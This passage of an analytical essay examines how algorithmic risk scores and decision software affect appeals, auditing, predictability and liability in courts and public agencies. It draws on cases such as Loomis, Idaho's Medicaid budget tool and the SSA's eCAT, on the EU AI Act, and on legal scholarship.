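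Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut compliance costs. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The package has not yet altered Article 22. The governments' text would also let organisations treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can prove "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Someone who asks once about a refused loan should not be affected.

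### What a successful challenge brings

The court upheld Loomis's sentence, but reports on later defendants had to include a written warning to the judge. It states that the tool's weights are secret, the score describes groups rather than individuals, some studies have raised questions about racial bias, nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and its makers did not develop it for sentencing. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' rights. The warning leaves judges with a hard task because it doesn't explain how much to discount a high score.

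The Idaho recipients won far more. In 2016 Winmill gave the state 90 days to plan better testing of the tool, access to the booklet at hearings, a written standard for raising a budget and a committed helper for everyone who appealed. A settlement followed that year. But the state missed a June 2022 deadline for a new tool and still had none when the US District Court for the District of Idaho took up the case again in 2025. By then a court-appointed special master was helping the parties choose one.

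Meanwhile, the state had chosen a replacement assessment and tried to keep its manual secret too. In 2023 the court called for a plan to disclose the manual in some budget appeals, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). It later refused to reconsider. The early order restoring old budgets probably helped many recipients more than the final victory did. A jailed defendant needs an equally quick remedy, because a ruling that arrives after his trial can't undo the weeks he spent in custody.

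### The people who appeal

The Idaho case is good evidence that a recorded rule can be easier to challenge than an official's impression. If assessors had set each budget by instinct, the lawyers would have had no formula to request and no discarded records to count, and they might have had to fight thousands of separate cases. Loomis's appeal shows how hard an impression can be to challenge. He also objected that the sentencing judge had assumed he was involved in the shooting, which he had never admitted. The judge said he found the state's version more consistent with the facts, and the Supreme Court let that assessment stand.

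But challenging the formula took four years and thousands of pages of filings. Lawyers' fees had reached $400,234 by 2016, before the work on the final motions. The state had to pay these fees only because the recipients won. Few people with a small benefit at stake could begin such a case by themselves.

Even an ordinary budget appeal in Idaho was difficult. Penny Klossner, a coordinator who helped recipients with appeals, testified that collecting documents and finding witnesses took hours, and the hearing took another two to four. She said that none of her clients could have managed alone and that most could not read the notice. The state did not pay coordinators specifically for this work, and almost 39 per cent of recipients had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that appeals were filed for people who had no one to help them, a programme manager replied, "I'm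 not aware that we do anything." Hearing officers had no power to change a budget, so a recipient who persuaded one could only have the case sent back to the department.

Losses at each step add up, even when most people get through it. Suppose the invented welfare agency acts on every flag and wrongly accuses 950 honest claimants. If seven in ten of them get through each of the five steps, only 17 per cent (0.7⁵) get through them all, so appeals clear about 160 people and leave 790 wrongly accused. If nine in ten get through each step, 389 are still wrongly accused.

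The 100 missed frauds stay undetected in either case, because a claimant who keeps money he wasn't entitled to has no reason to complain. People harmed by a false negative often can't appeal. A child whom a hotline worker leaves in danger doesn't know about the score, and the victim of a crime committed by a released defendant learns of the mistake too late. Prosecutors are a partial exception because they can argue against release, but they must do so before anyone knows how the defendant will behave.

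Idaho's budgets had the same imbalance. The state pointed out that the average recipient spent less than the tool allowed. Some budgets may have been too high, or some people may have been unable to find the care they needed. Nobody appeals a budget for being too high, so the hearings could not show which explanation was right.

An agency that judged its tool by successful appeals would see 160 false positives and no false negatives. It might raise the threshold for a flag, even if missed frauds were the more serious error. If the steps of an appeal were so hard that almost nobody completed them, the agency would see hardly any errors and might conclude that the tool worked well.

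## Is the combined process harder to audit than a human one?

Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices and can afford to contest. An auditor can examine every case, including those nobody complained about, and look for patterns that no single claimant could prove. A tool should make this work easier, because an auditor can rerun it with different facts.

### Rerunning the tool

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect in a model's decisions than in a person's. A judge accused of treating Black defendants more harshly may lie, or may not know why he ruled as he did, and nobody can rerun the case with only the defendant's race changed. With a model, an auditor can change one input, keep the others the same and compare the scores. The auditor can also check which data the developers used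 and which outcome they chose to predict. If one group gets higher scores, these checks help show whether the gap comes from the outcome, the inputs, the formula or a real difference between the groups.

An auditor can find out what a complex model will produce only by running it, so reading the code is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require storage of every component, including the training data.

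Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) add in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that a model's faults are easier to correct than a person's. New York City's old pretrial tool recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. Its replacement, which their research centre helped to build, recommended release for 83.9 and 83.5 per cent respectively. The city also chose a much more lenient threshold, so the new formula may not be the only reason the gap narrowed. An auditor could check by running the new formula with the old threshold.

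The judges then made their decisions, and white defendants ended up 3 percentage points more likely to be released. Rerunning the tool cannot explain that gap, which might come from bias, private information or a difference in the charges.

Kleinberg and colleagues concede in a footnote that overrides bring back the ambiguity of human decisions, though an auditor can at least see where they happened. Agreement between the judge and the tool is harder to interpret. Dane County's judge usually matched the recommendations even without seeing them, so an auditor can't tell from a single case whether the printout changed the ruling. The auditor can rerun the tool with different facts to see what the judge would have read, but not how he would have ruled.

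### One wrongful detention with a full record

Take again the man whose file contains somebody else's missed court date. Suppose he can't pay the bail, spends three weeks in jail, and attends every hearing after his release. To find out what went wrong, an auditor needs a record like this invented one, which uses Dane County's cut-offs:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | One missed court date, from online court records |
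| Tool version | The points table in force that month |
| Output | 5 for missing court, 3 for a new arrest, no violence flag |
| Threshold and recommendation | A 5 means a small cash bail |
| Judge's view before seeing the printout | Signature bond |
| Ruling and reason | Cash bail of $500, "missed court before" |
| Later outcomes | He attended every hearing; 30 per cent of people with a 5 who got a signature bond missed court |

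The auditor first removes the false entry and reruns the same version of the tool. The score falls to 4 and the recommendation becomes a signature bond. The false entry probably changed the ruling too, because the judge had favoured a signature bond until he read the printout, and he then gave the missed date as his reason.

The threshold may also be wrong. Suppose the county treats a missed court date as twice as bad as a needless bail order, so bail is justified only if the risk of missing court is above 33 per cent. If people with a score of 5 have a 30 per cent risk, even someone who really had missed a court date should have received a signature bond. But the 30 per cent comes only from people whom judges released on a signature bond. Judges may have chosen the safer ones, so the auditor cannot prove that the threshold is wrong, though they can prove the data error.

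One case can't show whether the model is faulty, and auditors need to check the recommendation separately. If cash bail rarely makes people return to court, as the final Dane County results suggest, then it was the wrong recommendation for a score of 5, even if the score was accurate.

### What each missing item hides

Suppose the county didn't keep the inputs, output and recommendation from that day, and the clerks have since corrected the database, so rerunning the tool now gives a 4. The auditor would see a judge who favoured a signature bond, apparently read a printout recommending the same, and then ordered bail because of a missed court date that doesn't exist, so the error would look like the judge's. Researchers avoided this mistake when studying Allegheny's faulty scores because they could compare the score each worker had seen with a recalculated one.

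If only the tool's version is missing and the county has since changed the points table, a lower score on the rerun might come from the corrected entry or from the new table.

If the judge's view before he saw the tool's output wasn't recorded, the record shows only that he agreed with the tool. He might already have been about to order bail because of the police affidavit. The only other evidence of whether the tool influenced him would be his own account, as in the Loomis case.

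If the reason is missing, the auditor knows that the judge changed his mind but not why. Something the prosecutor said after the judge recorded his first view may have changed it, rather than the tool. Many systems would have no reason on file because they require one only for an override, and this judge followed the recommendation. That rule leaves the least explanation when a tool has misled someone. Even a recorded reason is only moderately good evidence, because people often construct explanations for their choices afterwards.

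Without records of later outcomes, the auditor could still prove the data error but would have no reason to suspect that the threshold was wrong. If a file had no false entries, nobody could then tell whether the detention was needless or justified.

An auditor reviewing a judge who worked without a tool would have the ruling, the stated reason, some outcomes and whatever was in the file. The combined process is easier to audit than the unaided judge's if the county keeps the whole record. If the county keeps only the signed order, the combined process is harder to audit, because an error has more possible causes and the auditor has no evidence to tell them apart.

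### How past decisions change the data

Even a complete record can mislead developers who use it to test or retrain the tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that recorded outcomes are affected by what officials did in earlier cases.

Suppose 100 people each have a 40 per cent risk of missing court, and the tool scores them correctly. The county responds by phoning them before their hearings, and only 20 miss court. An auditor who compares the forecast of 40 with the result of 20 will wrongly conclude that the tool overestimates risk. A model retrained on these cases will estimate a 20 per cent risk for similar people. If the county then stops the calls, 40 in every 100 will miss court again.

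Fraud checks can hide a tool's errors completely. The invented welfare agency had 500 fraudulent claims, and its tool flagged 400 of them. If staff investigate only flagged claims and recognise every fraud among them, the agency's records will show that the tool caught all 400 known frauds, even though it missed one in five of the actual frauds. Retraining on those records would treat the 100 missed frauds as honest claims. If most of them came from self-employed people, the new model would give self-employed people lower fraud scores and miss even more fraud among them. Collecting more data in the same way would repeat the mistake.

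The wrongly jailed man's case could also enter the next dataset. People in jail are more likely to plead guilty, and a conviction adds points to a PSA score. At his next arrest, the clerks might score him correctly from an accurate record that includes a conviction he would not have without the first mistake. To trace such effects, an auditor needs to know what score the official saw in each old case and how the official responded to it.

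### Disability claims and the order of the screens

Software can also shape the explanation an official records for a decision. The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits, and state agencies make most of the initial decisions. In 2009 the Administration began introducing the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) nationwide. The tool took examiners through the legal test for disability without making any predictions. Under that test, examiners consider in order whether the claimant is working, whether she has a severe impairment, whether it meets the criteria in an official list, whether she can do her old job, and whether she can do any other.

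*The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) reports that eCAT showed each screen based on the examiner's earlier answers. If the examiner entered that a claimant was working, for instance, eCAT asked a series of questions about the work. It then produced a Disability Determination Explanation, the document that later reviewers read. Users told the inspectors that the tool made it difficult to miss a step and that other parts of the agency found the reasoning easier to follow.

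But the inspectors also learned of a state agency where the eCAT team had not trained three of the four offices. These offices reported that most examiners decided the claim first and filled in the screens afterwards, so the explanation did not always contain the full rationale. A reviewer would have read a sequence of steps that the examiner had not followed. An earlier study at one site found no significant change in the quality of claims processed with eCAT, so more uniform explanations did not necessarily mean better decisions.

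Talbert (2026) argues more broadly in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that if the required screens leave out a line of reasoning that the law allows, that reasoning never appears in the official explanation, and a court has no reason to ask why it is missing. His main example is a software update that stopped examiners from using rule 204.00 to settle a claim automatically. He argues that the agency thereby changed how the legal standard worked without changing the regulation.

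The agency's own manual weakens this example. The Social Security Administration (2024) states there that rule 204.00 "never directs a determination" and may serve only as a framework for one. If that policy is older than the update, the software enforced an existing limit. Talbert himself writes that the update prevented inadvertent use of the rule.

eCAT is no longer in use, though he also describes it as mandatory today. According to a September 2024 archive note on the Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, eCAT no longer exists and DCPS has fully replaced the older systems. Part of the manual, the Social Security Administration's *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations*, still mentions eCAT. Even in 2010, one of the state agencies the inspectors visited did not require its experienced examiners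 to use eCAT.

Talbert's concern could still apply to DCPS. The Social Security Administration's *Rationale Preparation (Initial Claims)* (2026), revised in March, requires examiners to choose the medical result from a fixed list and discuss each issue in a designated section. However, the list includes "Other", and examiners must explain in their own words how they used their judgment, so an unusual argument can enter the record if the examiner thinks of it. The explanation alone won't show which options the screen offered, or whether the examiner had decided before opening the screen. An auditor would need old versions of the screens and the time of each entry. Talbert asks agencies to disclose how their systems order and restrict an official's choices, and to consider consulting the public before major changes.

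### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help judges apply the law to the facts or help agencies decide who qualifies for benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.

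These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for courts and benefit agencies, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the wrongly jailed man's case, the logs required by Article 12 should preserve much of the tool's part of the record. But the article does not require anyone to record what the judge thought before he saw the score, or why he followed it. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The Utah study counted new arrests over two years, so logs could be deleted before a similar study ended. Both articles would probably not apply to a fixed rule such as Australia's wage averaging, because the Act's definition of AI excludes rules written entirely by people.

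Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including the European Commission's original proposal for the Act, and compared their requirements with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies assign to them. They defer to wrong outputs, often override correct ones, and give more weight to whatever the tool emphasises. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

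Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An audit that examined only the detective's work would have missed the decision to buy and use the system.

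Green finds a similar evasion in the Loomis judgment, which upheld the sentence on the ground that the score had made no difference. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Defenders of oversight can point to Allegheny's hotline workers, who corrected many wrong scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan think researchers can study the unsolved question of when a judge should override a tool. Green wants agencies to stop using a tool that omits essential considerations if they can't add them. Applied strictly, this rule might exclude most pretrial tools, since no score can include everything that comes up at a hearing. Judges would then decide unaided, and they also make mistakes and leave fewer records. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

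He would keep people in these decisions but require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it. The agency could use the tool only after public review and approval. Dane County's PSA would probably fail this test, because its trial found no significant improvement, while the Colorado child-protection tool might narrowly pass. Such evidence comes from using a tool on real cases, so the rule would need an exception for trials. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but it does not require public approval or proof that officials decide better with the tool.

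### What three audit designs can reveal

An agency could keep testing its tool by withholding the score in a random share of cases. Comparing those cases with the rest would show how the score affects decisions and outcomes on average, though it can't explain an individual ruling. Continued testing would also show changes over time, such as the fading effect of Virginia's sentencing scores.

A trial also needs many cases. It would need about 480 cash-bail recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual level of significance, a rise in cash bail as large as Dane County's (from 43 to 52 per cent). It would need about 32,000 cases in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 29 to 28 per cent. Most counties can therefore find out whether a score changes decisions much sooner than they can find out whether it prevents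 mistakes.

If officials record a judgment before they see the score, an auditor can see in each case whether the official changed their mind and in which direction, and can compare the official's own errors with the tool's. The software should lock the first answer, or busy officials may look at the score and fill in their "independent" view afterwards, much as the untrained eCAT users did. Even an honest first answer may differ from what the official would have decided without a tool, because someone who knows a score is coming may read the file less carefully. An official might also stick to a first answer to avoid looking inconsistent.

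Neither of these designs would find the frauds that the welfare agency's tool and staff both miss. To find any of them, the agency has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. A random tenth of those claims would contain about 10 of the 100 missed frauds, but could easily contain 4 or 16 by chance. Even if investigators recognised every fraud in the sample, the agency would learn only that the tool had missed between about 40 and 160. That is still much better than its records, which show zero. A random sample would also give developers some training data that the tool had not selected.

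In a bail court, the hidden errors are mostly needless detentions. To count them, the court would have to release a random sample of the defendants whom judges want to detain, which few courts would accept. The closest substitute is to compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, as researchers did in New York, but a county with only one bail judge can't do that.

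## Does the law become more predictable and cheaper to use?

Someone deciding whether to settle a claim, apply for a benefit or plead guilty needs to know, before any appeal or audit, what an official is likely to decide and how much it will cost to find out. The decision often depends on which official gets the case.

Asylum outcomes can differ greatly from judge to judge. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Differences in the merits of their cases can hardly explain a gap of that size.

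The Harris County bail figures are harder to interpret. Manchanda and colleagues describe the 55 per cent agreement between magistrates on similar cases as close to random guessing. But the magistrates refused a personal bond (release without a cash payment) in 82.5 per cent of all cases studied, and two people refusing at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time. Either refusal rates differ widely between magistrates, or the matched cases were unlike the rest.

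### Why optional advice can widen the gap

A score gives every official the same starting point, which should bring their decisions closer together if they all use it to the same extent. Suppose a strict judge releases 40 per cent of a group of similar defendants and a lenient judge releases 60 per cent. A new tool recommends release for 80 per cent. If a judge follows the tool in a share *a* of cases, whatever it recommends, and otherwise rules as before, the new release rate is:

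(1 − a) × old rate + a × 80%

| Who follows the tool in half of cases | Strict judge releases | Lenient judge releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Only the strict judge | 60% | 60% | None |
| Only the lenient judge | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

The scenario in the last row is a realistic danger, because a tool that usually recommends release will appeal most to judges who already favour release. Equal release rates don't guarantee consistency, since two judges can each release 60 per cent and still choose different people.

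The evidence from Kentucky and New York shows that judges follow the tools unevenly. It doesn't show whether the tools narrow or widen the differences between judges, because nobody knows how much those judges would have differed without them. A court with many judges could find out by withholding the score in a random share of cases and comparing how much release rates vary between judges with and without it.

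Another approach is to show judges where they disagree. Manchanda and colleagues searched for combinations of facts on which particular pairs of magistrates would disagree. They predicted that one pair would disagree in 85 per cent of cases where someone charged with family assault had received a new charge while on pretrial release. A county could write a guideline for that situation without scoring anyone, but it would still have to decide which magistrate was right.

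### Turning vague standards into precise rules

A more ambitious use of prediction is to replace discretion with a rule. Lawyers distinguish rules, which largely settle the result in advance, from standards, which leave more to the official's judgment. Harris County has a rule that automatically releases people arrested for most minor offences. In the remaining cases it applies a standard, under which a magistrate who wants to require cash bail must find "clear and convincing evidence" of a risk.

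In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued that predictive software could combine the certainty of a rule with the flexibility of a standard. Lawmakers would choose a goal, such as safe driving, and the software would turn it into an instruction for each situation, perhaps a speed limit based on the driver, road and weather. The driver would know what the law required before driving, instead of learning from a court afterwards whether she had driven reasonably.

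Such a rule could be precise and still make no sense to the people it binds. The driver can obey a limit of 38 without knowing why it is 38, what would change it or whether it is a mistake. She can't plan next week's journey around it, and voters can't debate it as they could a limit of 40. Anyone without the software would know less about the law than before. People can argue about what "reasonable" means without access to a database, although ordinary standards are hard to interpret too.

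### What should a court do with an 80 per cent chance?

Even with a perfect forecast of what courts would do, a court would still have to decide what to order. Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, give the example of a cyclist who sues a delivery company for $1 million after one of its drivers injures her. The company is liable only if the driver is its employee, not an independent contractor. Canadian courts decide this by weighing many factors, such as how much control the company has over the driver and whether he uses his own car. Software trained on past judgments gives an 80 per cent chance that a court would call him an employee.

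It may seem obvious that the cyclist should win, because 80 per cent is more than half. That reasoning works for disputed facts. Suppose a blurred photograph gives an 80 per cent chance that the car was this driver's. It either was or wasn't, and a court that always sides with the likelier answer will be right in 80 of 100 such cases. A court that matched the odds, finding against the driver in a random 80 cases and for him in the other 20, would be right in only 68. (The article gives 72, but its own components, 64 and 4, add up to 68.)

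Whether the driver is an employee has no hidden answer of that kind. The forecast means that out of 100 cases like this one, courts would find for the cyclist in 80 and for the company in 20. There are several ways to turn it into an award on a $1 million claim:

| Method | 80% chance | 51% chance | 49% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
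| Proportional | $800,000 | $510,000 | $490,000 | $50,000 |
| Weighted lottery | $1,000,000 in 80 of 100 cases | $1,000,000 in 51 of 100 | $1,000,000 in 49 of 100 | $1,000,000 in 5 of 100 |

Under the all-or-nothing method, companies facing 100 claims like the cyclist's would pay $100 million, whereas courts would have awarded $80 million. A hundred claimants with a 20 per cent chance of winning would get nothing, instead of $20 million between them. The method would also affect the many disputes that never reach a judge. Today the cyclist and the company would probably settle for around $800,000, but if they knew the court would follow the software, they would settle for close to $1 million. Claims with a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of winning now settle for similar sums, but the first would become worthless and the second would be worth the full amount.

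Proportional awards keep the total at $80 million and leave settlements roughly where they are. But no claimant gets what a court would have ordered. Eighty claimants each get $200,000 too little, and 20 companies each pay $800,000 they would not have owed. These differences total $32 million, compared with $20 million under the all-or-nothing method. Even a company with only a 5 per cent chance of losing would always have to pay something.

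The better method depends on why courts would disagree. If one judge in five simply favours companies, a uniform result stops the outcome from depending on which judge hears the case. If the software is missing relevant facts, some of the 20 companies may deserve to win. Harris County's records include two family-assault cases that looked alike in the data but ended differently because one assault was more serious. An all-or-nothing rule based on those data would have given both cases the same result.

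Casey and Niblett also consider letting software decide only claims whose chance of success is below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. This would change few results, but courts would be tempted to widen the range to clear more cases. If the judge treats the forecast as one of several considerations, the conversion problem disappears, but much of the time saving may disappear too. Delay is a serious problem in civil courts. In Ontario, nearly 15 per cent of civil cases take more than two years to resolve.

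Forecasts would also give the parties something new to dispute. Two models can produce forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent from the same facts, and under the all-or-nothing method the choice between them would be worth $1 million. This could happen often in close cases, since even equally accurate models can give different results for the same person, as the two university admissions models usually did.

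### Forecasts can decide which cases reach court

A forecast can change the law even if no judge sees it, because lawyers can use it to choose their clients. In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023), Charlotte Alexander describes a California woman, Emily B., who sought child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins conceived during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided a case like it. In 2005 the state's Supreme Court reasoned from earlier cases about other unusual families and ordered Elisa to pay. Alexander doubts that software trained on past cases would have predicted a good chance of success for Emily. If her lawyer had relied on such a forecast and turned her away, the court could not have made the new rule in her case.

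A low forecast can then prevent the cases that might correct it. Suppose courts have upheld a new kind of claim in 2 of 10 cases, and lawyers accept only claims with at least a 30 per cent chance of success. They stop bringing the new claims, so the record stays at 2 out of 10, even if judges have since changed their minds and would now uphold 6 out of 10. This is the selective labels problem again, because no one sees how the claims that lawyers turn down would have been decided. Alexander calls the result "endogenous" law, meaning that the law's past outputs become its inputs. David Freeman Engstrom, who edited the book containing her chapter, had already warned with Jonah Gelbach that prediction could take away the law's ability to adapt.

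Alexander's argument relies partly on the fact that machine-learning systems had difficulty reasoning by analogy. This objection is weaker against today's language models. But even a system that reasons well could correctly predict that a new claim will probably fail, and the problem arises when lawyers treat that low chance as a reason not to bring it.

Lawyers avoided claims they thought hard to win before they had software to forecast results. In 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues documented employment lawyers moving away from discrimination claims, which they thought hard to win, towards claims for unpaid wages. Some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Better forecasts might strengthen this habit, or they might weaken it by helping lawyers take on enough safe claims to pay for riskier ones, or by revealing neglected claims that are stronger than lawyers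 assume. Alexander considers the overall effect an open empirical question.

The forecasts may also be less reliable than they look. Some academic models predict a ruling from the court's own summary of the facts, which a judge or clerk may have written after the court had decided the case. Commercial databases differ even on basic counts. When researchers searched for the summary-judgment opinions one Texas judge had issued in patent cases, the products returned between 9 and 32.

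Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that rules become more permanent when courts translate them into algorithms. Common-law judges already tend to follow precedent, and software adds another barrier to change because somebody has to revise the code as well as the doctrine. Crootof fears the law would stagnate and judges would lose legitimacy.

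Revising a tool may be technically easy, since a points table is simple to change. But institutions can be slow to replace a bad method after tribunals or courts have rejected it, as they were with Robodebt and Idaho's budget tool. The risk of lock-in therefore depends largely on who can order a revision and whether they have a reason to.

### When is a more complex rule worth its cost?

A more detailed rule can fit individual cases better, but people have to learn it and officials have to apply it. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow set out this trade-off in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995). In simplified form, a more complex rule is worth having if:

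errors avoided × harm per error > number of cases × extra cost per case + cost of writing the rule

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims a year. A simple rule gets 60 of them wrong, a detailed one gets 30 wrong, and each error does $2,000 of harm. The detailed rule prevents $60,000 of harm a year. If it costs the agency and the claimant $20 each per claim, the yearly cost is $40,000, so the detailed rule is worthwhile unless it was very expensive to write.

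Software can make complex rules cheaper to apply, which makes more of them worth having. But it may lower costs for only one side. Suppose the agency now considers a further set of exceptions that would prevent five more errors, for a total benefit of $10,000. With software, the exceptions cost the agency only $1 per claim, or $1,000 a year. Claimants must spend another $15 each to understand them, or $15,000 in total. An agency that ignores the claimants' costs will adopt the exceptions, although their combined cost of $16,000 exceeds the benefit.

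Kaplow's model also allows for people who decide that a complex rule isn't worth learning. The rule's finer distinctions can't guide these people's behaviour but may still make the eventual ruling more accurate. Software that explains the rules to the public could therefore improve foreseeability more than software that only helps the agency apply them.

The law professor Peter Schuck used a broader definition in *Legal Complexity* (1992), calling a legal system complex if its rules are dense, technical, spread across many institutions and uncertain in their results. A tool can reduce one of these features while increasing others. Dane County's published formula, for example, made the recommendation easy to predict but gave defence lawyers more to check before challenging it.

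### Cheap claims and crowded courts

Generative AI lowers a different cost, that of writing legal documents. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) describes a housekeeper in New York whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid $300. American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, so an hour of advice would have cost nearly as much as a week's missing wages. She said she had been "stiffed" and did not mention a breach of contract. An AI assistant could help someone like her recognise that she has a legal claim and then write it.

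There may be many such claims. Arbel cites estimates that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year, while state courts handle about 100 million cases. If 5 per cent of those problems became lawsuits, state courts would have 6 million more cases, an increase of 6 per cent. Even a small increase can cause long delays if a court is already at its limit. A court that can decide 1,000 cases a month but receives 1,060 will have a backlog of 720 after a year, and the backlog will keep growing.

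Arbel expects courts and legislatures to respond by adjusting "legal thermostats". They might raise fees, demand more evidence at the start of a case, or dismiss more claims as too small to matter. The housekeeper could then afford to file her claim but might no longer have a legal remedy. In the yardstick's terms, each filing would cost less, but the total cost of decisions, D, might rise and more valid claims might fail.

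This is a forecast, based on estimates of unmet need rather than of new lawsuits. Many people with a legal problem may not want to sue, and a well-written letter might resolve the matter without a court. Cheaper drafting will also produce more abusive claims, and Arbel doesn't pretend to know the balance between good and bad ones. He wants courts to start adopting AI now so that they can handle more cases without narrowing people's rights. If courts used AI to decide cases as well as manage them, they would have to work out how to turn a prediction with 80 per cent probability into an order.

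### Who should pay when the tool is wrong?

Faster decisions save little if nobody checks the tool, and people may check less if someone else will pay for mistakes. The liability model by Obidzinski and Oytana shows how this works. A manufacturer chooses how accurate to make a tool and what to charge for it. The user sees its prediction and decides how much effort to put into her own judgment. If the tool predicts that a risky decision is safe, a full check is worth this much to her:

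her share of liability × perceived chance that the tool is wrong × chance that a check reveals a reason to hold back × harm

Suppose the harm is $100,000, the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and a full check has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a reason not to act. If the user bears all the liability, the check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $10,000, to her. If she wrongly believes that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, the check seems worth only $5,000. If she believes this and the manufacturer takes on half the liability, the check seems worth only $2,500.

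In the model, making the user fully liable is the better rule if she judges the tool's accuracy correctly. She then has the right incentive to check, and she will pay more for a better tool, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve it. If she overestimates accuracy, sharing liability with the manufacturer can help under some conditions, even though it directly reduces her incentive to check. For example, she may also overvalue improvements, leading the manufacturer to spend too much on accuracy. Making the manufacturer bear part of the liability can curb that spending, and she may check more carefully when she knows the tool is less accurate. In an earlier version of the model, *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022), a simpler remedy generally produced the best result. It made the manufacturer liable if the tool fell below a minimum quality,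 provided that a court could apply such a standard.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes instead that the user can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. In its model, an expert such as a lawyer chooses between a safe action, such as settling, and a risky one, such as going to trial. A generative AI system gives her advice that is either reliable or a hallucination, which is right only by chance. If 60 per cent of its answers are reliable, it is right 80 per cent of the time. The expert can pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some hallucinations. If a risky choice does harm, she also loses some reputation, even if someone else pays the damages.

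Making the expert liable gives her the right incentives to check and to choose between the two actions. But the developer then invests nothing in extra accuracy, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. Making the developer liable encourages investment, but the expert will then often check too little and take too many risks, since the developer pays for the harm. She may also become too cautious. If she cares about her reputation and knows that she won't check, she may avoid the tool and choose the safe action even when checked advice would have justified the risky one.

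De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should bear the liability only when it is essential to make her check the tool. Once the tool is accurate enough not to need checking, the developer should bear it. Until then, improving the tool can do harm, because experts may stop checking it while their checks are still needed. A possible compromise is to free the expert from liability only if she checked, but a court would need evidence that she did.

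Both models are theoretical, and they apply more directly to lawyers, companies and some agencies than to judges, who in the United States are generally immune from damages for their rulings. Judges mainly risk blame, and a tool's recommendation can reduce that blame much as a liability rule can reduce a user's damages by shifting them to the developer.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about whether buyers can recognise a more accurate tool. Courts that buy a secret formula such as COMPAS, without a local study of how well it works, resemble the buyers in De Chiara and colleagues' model, who cannot tell which tool is more accurate. Independent, published tests would let buyers reward accuracy, which would make it safer to leave liability with the tool's users.
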